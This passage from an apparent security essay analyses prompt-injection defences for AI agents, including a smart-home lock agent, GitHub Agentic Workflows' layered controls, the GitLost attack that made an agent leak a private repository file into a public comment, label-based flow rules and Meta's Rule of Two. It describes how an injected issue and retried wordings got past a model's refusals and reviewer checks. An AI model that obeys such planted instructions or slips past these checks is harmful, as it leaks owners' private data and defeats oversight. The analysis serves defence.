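| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| No event from a stranger, and nothing derived from one, can lead to an unlock unless the owner confirms it on a separate channel | A false claim of consent opening the door |
| Each confirmation covers one door, works once and expires within minutes; no answer means no | Reuse of an old approval, or its use for another door |
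| Stored notes and scheduled jobs keep the labels of everything they came from | A note that waits for a better moment |
| Every route to the lock goes through the same gate, which refuses any request it has no rule for | An agent finding another way after a refusal |
| The house agent can message the owner without asking | Needless questions about ordinary deliveries |

With these rules, the harmless delivery goes as before, and the owner learns about the heavy box. When the note falsely claims consent, the house agent can still treat it as true and request the unlock. The gate finds the note among the request's sources and sends a question to the owner's phone. Ordinary code writes the question, which states that the courier's system reports a delivery between two and three and that the request to open the door follows from a note by an unknown writer. An owner who never agreed has a good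 chance of noticing.

The rules don't protect an owner who approves the wrong person. The labels can establish that a webhook came from the courier, but not that the courier sent the driver at the door. A smart-home monitor like the one in *AegisMCP* (Zhan, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) could raise an alert about an unusual unlock at night, but it wouldn't block it.

The owner also has to decide which events to treat as coming from a stranger. A forged "owner: home" event can arrive with valid credentials and get a trusted label, and the gate would then let the door open without confirmation. It is safer for the lock to require confirmation after any event, even one from the owner's own sensors.

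## What does a full deployed design look like, and how did one fail?

GitHub Agentic Workflows is a useful case because GitHub has published its design in detail and many of the events it handles come from strangers. GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which hold their code and discussions. A repository's maintainers can describe a task, such as replying to new issues, in ordinary language and choose which events start an agent to do it.

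The agent runs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation system. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, everything in an ordinary Actions job shares one trust domain, so a manipulated agent could read stored credentials and contact any server. GitHub therefore assumed that the agent would misbehave and put most restrictions outside the model.

### A new issue's route through the system

Suppose a stranger reports a bug in a public repository whose maintainers have set up an agent to comment on new issues. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the steps between the report and the agent's comment.

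First, ordinary code checks the role and permissions of whoever triggered the run. If this check fails, nothing else runs. Otherwise, code cleans the issue's text. It reformats @mentions so that they notify nobody, turns HTML tags into plain text in parentheses, strips control characters, replaces links to untrusted sites with "(redacted)" and cuts off any text beyond half a megabyte. This blocks tricks that depend on formatting, but an instruction in plain English passes through unchanged. The words in a hidden HTML comment also get through, because the code removes only the brackets that hid them.

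*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes another filter that ranks content by the author's relationship to the project and by whether a maintainer has endorsed it. Merged code ranks highest, followed by content from owners, members and collaborators, then content from other contributors. Content from strangers with no history ranks near the bottom, just above content from blocked users. A maintainer can raise an item's rank with a label or, if the workflow allows it, a thumbs-up.

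Since March 17, 2026, public repositories have by default admitted only content from collaborators and above, according to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026). That setting is little use to an agent that reads bug reports from the public, and GitHub Next suggests a lower one for such agents. GitHub describes the filter as acting on what the agent's tools return. The text of the issue that started the run can take another path, entering the prompt straight after cleaning, so the filter may not cover it.

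The agent then reads the issue and works out a reply. It has permission to read the project but not to change it, and it runs in a container (an isolated environment) with no access tokens inside. Separate programs hold the tokens. One forwards the agent's requests to the language model, and another, the tool gateway, forwards its requests to GitHub. A firewall limits which websites the agent can reach.

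The agent can't post its reply itself. It can only file a request, which waits until the agent has finished. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, states the rule formally for every workflow:

permissions(agent) ∩ {issues: write, pull-requests: write, contents: write, …} = ∅

The agent has no permission to make changes, so even an attacker who controls it completely can't alter anything on GitHub directly.

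Before the request leaves the agent's environment, code masks any of the workflow's passwords or tokens that appear in it. It looks for exact matches, so it recognises only the secrets it already knows. A second AI agent then reviews the request. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, this reviewer checks for prompt injection, leaked credentials and malicious code. It gives a yes or no for each, and a single yes stops the run. By default the reviewer uses the same model as the first agent, so an attack that misled the first agent has a fair chance of misleading the reviewer.

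Finally, ordinary code checks the request against limits the maintainers have set, such as three pull requests per run, and removes unwanted links. A job with only the permissions needed for that kind of request then carries it out, so the job that posts comments, for example, can't change code.

GitHub's privileged side is ordinary code, so it is much closer to OpenSSH's monitor than the house agent is. Most of the screening happens after the low-privilege agent finishes, when there is a proposed action to examine as well as the incoming text. The action is often easier to judge than the text. For example, a proposal to open 40 pull requests breaks a limit of three, however the attacker worded the instruction behind it.

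A comment is harder to screen, because the maintainers want the agent to post comments and a comment can contain almost anything.

### GitLost

On July 6, 2026, Noma Security published an attack that used this opening. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The workflow read the issue's title and body, could post a comment in reply, and could read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

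The attacker opened an issue in the organisation's public repository that looked like a routine business request. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched a file from a private repository, and the file's contents appeared in a public comment. The attacker needed no access to the organisation and no stolen password.

Noma ran this test on its own repositories, and the leaked file was a README (a project's introductory page), so the leak exposed no customer data. Levi tried several wordings before finding one that the model did not refuse. The test shows that the leak was possible but gives little idea of how often an attack would succeed.

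According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, the agent's tools can by default read the current repository and all public ones, but need extra authorisation to read other private repositories. Someone has to grant that more dangerous access, perhaps so that the agent can answer questions involving several projects, and it then also applies when the agent is answering a stranger.

GitHub's descriptions of its layers suggest why none of them stopped the leak.

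| Layer | Likely reason it didn't help |
|---|---|
| Role check | An automation assigned the issue, so the stranger didn't trigger the run |
| Text cleaning | The attack was in plain English |
| Read-only permissions | The agent only had to read the file and request a comment |
| No tokens in the agent's container | The tool gateway used its own token to fetch the file |
| Firewall | The text left through GitHub itself |
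| Limits on writes | The maintainers had allowed comments |
| Threat detection | The README held no password or malicious code |

Threat detection probably had the best chance of catching the attack, because it also looks for signs of injection. GitHub turns it on automatically for workflows that can post comments, so either it missed the attack or the test ran without it. The reviewing agent can access only the first agent's output and some context from the run, not the repositories, so it would have had trouble telling that an ordinary-looking paragraph came from a private file.

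The tool gateway acted as a confused deputy. It held a token that the stranger lacked and used it on a request that began with the stranger. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi similarly calls the agent "a credentialed actor" with access to repositories that the attacker can't read.

GitHub's specification had considered some related threats, including leaked credentials and writes to repositories the agent should not change. But GitLost leaked ordinary text, and the agent's only write went to the issue it was supposed to answer. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes the technology executive Vijendra Malhotra, who argues that a private repository "was never a security boundary. It was an organisational one". In Malhotra's view, that boundary worked only while everyone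 who read the code was an employee.

### What code can fix

The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that, according to the researchers, no code change could fix the flaw, and that GitHub had not yet documented it. The researchers are probably right about the injection itself, for the reasons David C gives. But code can block the path from a private repository to a public comment even if the injection succeeds.

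GitHub Next describes rules that would do this. Like CaMeL, they depend on labels that the model can't change. Every agent and every piece of data carries a set of secrecy tags S, which record the private sources involved, and a set of integrity tags I, which record how far to trust it. For an agent a and a resource r, such as a file or an issue, the rules are:

- a may read r if S(r) ⊆ S(a) and I(a) ⊆ I(r)
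- a may write to r if S(a) ⊆ S(r) and I(r) ⊆ I(a)

For reading, I(a) is the minimum integrity the agent will accept.

In GitLost, the agent needed the private repository's tag in S(a) to read the file. A public issue has no secrecy tags, so S(r) is empty. S(a) is then not a subset of S(r), so the rule forbids the comment however the stranger words the request.

The rule requires an agent to have the tag before it reads anything private, so an agent cleared for a private repository couldn't comment on a public issue even if its reply used only public information. An organisation that wants agents to do both would have to run two agents or allow exceptions.

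When GitHub Next wrote about these rules, the system enforced only the integrity rules. It recorded where private data went but did not stop it from going there. GitHub Next warned that integrity filtering "cannot prevent leaks across repos", which is the weakness Noma demonstrated.

On July 12, six days after Noma's post, GitHub merged a pull request, GitHub's *feat* (2026), that lets maintainers opt out of limits on data flowing from private to public places. The tool gateway's specification already included those limits by default. One appears to restrict the agent to public repositories, and the other depends on whether the place the agent writes to is public. Maintainers can exempt individual tools, but they can't turn the limits off altogether in strict mode, which is the default.

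The pull request doesn't mention GitLost, so only the timing links the two. If the limits work as described, Noma's workflow should no longer be able to publish the private file. Repeating the test would provide better evidence of this than the settings do.

The discussion under the same pull request shows a minor failure in another layer. According to GitHub's documentation, a run stops and writes nothing if threat detection fails. In one of GitHub's own runs that day, the detection step failed to produce a result, but the workflow created its pull request anyway. Because it was running in a "warn mode", it attached a warning that someone must review the output by hand. Nothing suggests an attack, but maintainers who rely on the documented behaviour should check which mode they are using.

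GitHub's specification is also designed to prevent the kind of shared-cache weakness behind Clinejection. It keeps the agents' stored data in separate branches for each level of trust, so that a run exposed to strangers' text can't save data that a more trusted run would later load.

InfoQ reports that Noma advises keeping user content separate from the agent's instructions, but current models can't fully guarantee that separation. Noma also advises restricting each agent to the repositories it needs and limiting what it can disclose in public. These two measures are more dependable because code can enforce them.

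### The Rule of Two

A rule of thumb from October 2025 would have flagged Noma's workflow before anyone attacked it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

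If an agent needs all three, a person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to find another reliable way to check them.

Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's private mail to an attacker. The attack fails if the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders or has no private mail to leak. It also fails if the assistant can send mail only to trusted recipients, or if a person checks each draft and notices the problem.

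The workflow in GitLost had all three properties, and removing any one would have stopped the leak. If the agent had read only text from maintainers, it couldn't have answered the public. Having a person approve each comment would have used up much of the time the agent saved the maintainers. Limiting the agent to public repositories would probably have had the smallest drawback, unless good answers often depended on private code.

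GitHub's agent has no write permission, but it can in practice communicate with the outside because the system posts any comment the agent requests, as long as the comment passes the checks. A developer who looked only at the agent's permissions could count just two of the rule's properties and wrongly approve the design. Moving the write into a separate job helps only if that job can detect harmful requests, and this one had no way to detect private text.

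The house agent controls a lock and can open it, so it already has two of the three properties. It also has the third if the filter's handoff counts as untrusted input. Meta doesn't say when text passed between agents stops being untrusted, so it's safest to assume that it never does.

Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, called the rule a good starting point but not enough. It objected that human approval shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". The human testers' poor results in the Claude Code comparison support that objection, although an occasional question about a front door is much easier to answer.

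Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without thinking. It also says the rule is a poor fit for background processes, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. This seriously limits the rule's use for agents that respond to events, because often nobody is at the screen when a webhook or an issue arrives.

The diagram that accompanied Meta's rule made a stronger claim than the text. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the overlap between any two properties was labelled "Safe". But an agent that reads strangers' text and can write to a project may do harm without access to private data. GitHub's examples are flooding a repository with pointless issues and posting objectionable links. Meta's text claims only that the rule prevents the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and it lists spam, agents' mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems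 the rule doesn't solve.

Counting properties by session also misses sleeper channels, which take effect in a later session and which provenance gates are meant to stop.

### Agents with different clearance levels

GitHub's design mainly separates reading from writing. ConductorOne, whose software manages employees' access to company systems, describes a design that instead divides the handling of access requests among several agents with different clearance levels. These requests need careful screening because the requester wants a privilege and may give false reasons for it.

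Clearance levels could limit what an agent can read while it answers someone with less access, a limit that was missing in GitLost. The limit also has to follow the information from agent to agent. Otherwise, a high-clearance agent could pass private details to the agent that replies to the requester, which could then leak them. A high-clearance agent might also grant access because a lower-clearance agent accurately passed on a false justification, much as the house agent might open the door because of a false delivery note.

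ConductorOne's account is a vendor's description of another way to divide the work. It has no published attack tests, so it gives no evidence of how well that division resists an attacker.
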